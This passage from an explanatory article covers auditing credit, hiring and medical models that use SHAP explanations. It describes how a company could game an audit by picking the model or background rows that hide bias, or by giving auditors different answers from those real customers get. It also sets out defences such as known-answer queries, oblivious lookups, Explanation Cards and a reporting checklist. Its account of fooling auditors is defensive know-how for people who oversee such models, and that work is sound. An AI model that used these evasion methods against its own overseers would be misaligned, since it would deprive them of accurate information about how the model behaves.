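Chou and colleagues studied predictions, but the same approach could work for rankings. Retraining often changes SHAP rankings, so a company could train several models and keep the one in which age ranks lowest. The ranking would be correct for that model. To detect such a search, the auditor needs a plan, fixed in advance, for which models the company will train and how it will choose among them.

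Chou and colleagues also reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, covering areas such as credit, hiring, insurance and sentencing. Every area's rules require some documentation, but few routinely require more. In most areas, regulators or courts may ask to query the model or see its data or code. No area's rules require a company to set its search plan in advance.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that for some tasks, an auditor with enough data and computing power may do as well seeing only a model's outputs as with deeper access. Its examples include lie detection in language models, so the result may not carry over to credit scoring.

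### Checking the ranking against outcomes

An auditor should always compare a SHAP ranking with the model's actual decisions for each group. The disguised COMPAS model agreed with the openly biased one on 91% of defendants, so counting its decisions by race would have shown the bias that SHAP missed. Selecting background rows also changes only how SHAP explains any gap between men's and women's scores, so the gap itself remains.

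Three tests answer different questions:

- Approval rates by group show whether outcomes differ, whatever the cause.
- Error rates by group show whether the model wrongly rejects more people in one group, but they require knowing who would have repaid.
- Changing only the protected feature shows whether the model uses that column directly.

None of these alone establishes whether a difference is fair.

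Outcome tests can also be manipulated. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) consider a company that gives the auditor different answers from those it gives real customers. If the auditor splits 400 queries equally between two groups, the company can shrink the measured gap in approval rates by one percentage point by changing two answers.

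One defence is to include cases whose true answers the auditor already knows, perhaps from the company's public service. If 20 of the 400 queries were such cases and the company couldn't recognise them, the auditor would have only about a 10% chance of catching at least one of two changed answers. The chance would rise to about 64% if the company changed 20 answers, which is enough to hide a gap of ten points.

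Godinot and colleagues' method first requires the company to answer a much larger set of queries. A cryptographic technique then lets the auditor look up some of the answers without the company learning which ones. To be confident of hiding a gap, the company has to change far more answers, which makes the manipulation easier to detect.

### Has anyone manipulated SHAP in practice?

The published demonstrations of SHAP manipulation are experiments, and none of the papers documents a company doing it in practice. This is weak evidence about how common manipulation is, because successful manipulation would be hard to notice and outsiders seldom get enough access to look for it.

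Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, which lets the public search the company's advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found, without filtering scams systematically. The case didn't involve SHAP, but it shows that a company may adapt to an inspection when it can see the inspector's queries.

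### Explanation Cards

In October 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed that companies attach an Explanation Card to each explanation, stating which conclusions the explanation supports. Readers would then not need to know SHAP's pitfalls.

In one medical example, a doctor receives a SHAP explanation for a 43-year-old patient whose age has an attribution of −0.22. The card first defines a region containing the 50 patients most similar to this one. For each feature, it plots those patients' attributions and fits a curve through them. The program then changes the feature for every patient in the region, reruns the model and draws two dotted lines marking the largest and smallest changes in the prediction.

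The doctor can use the curve to estimate how the prediction would change with age if the lines are close together, but the card has a warning against doing so if they are far apart. The card includes a direct test of the model, which the attributions alone do not provide.

Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards could help companies meet Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires organisations using a high-risk system to be able to interpret its output. The requirement applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027. No user study has yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings. Because the company produces the card itself, an auditor would need to rerun the tests to guard against deception.

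### What a SHAP report should state

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use SHAP and similar methods. No standards body has adopted it. Three items define the question by specifying the model and its output, the features and their encoding, and the background data. Four describe the method, including how it fills in missing features and how many samples it uses. The last three cover evidence on whether the attributions change when someone scrambles the model, how accurate and stable they are, and which known problems apply.

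One of their examples shows why such a report still needs careful reading. It describes interventional Tree SHAP for a credit model with 14 features and 1,000 background rows, and includes the statement that there is no sampling error. That is true for those 1,000 rows, but another 1,000 might give a different ranking. The example also doesn't identify who chose the rows.

For an audit, a SHAP report should state:

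- the exact version of the model, and whether the attributions are in probabilities or log-odds;
- how each original field became a feature, and whether any recoding took place before training or only before the explanation;
- which background rows SHAP used, how many there were, and who selected them and how;
- how SHAP filled in missing features, and whether it excluded any inputs as unrealistic;
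- the software version, settings and random seed, including any limit on the number of features;
- the signed attributions, with their range over several runs and any ties in the ranking;
- approval and error rates for each protected group, and how many decisions change when only the protected feature changes.
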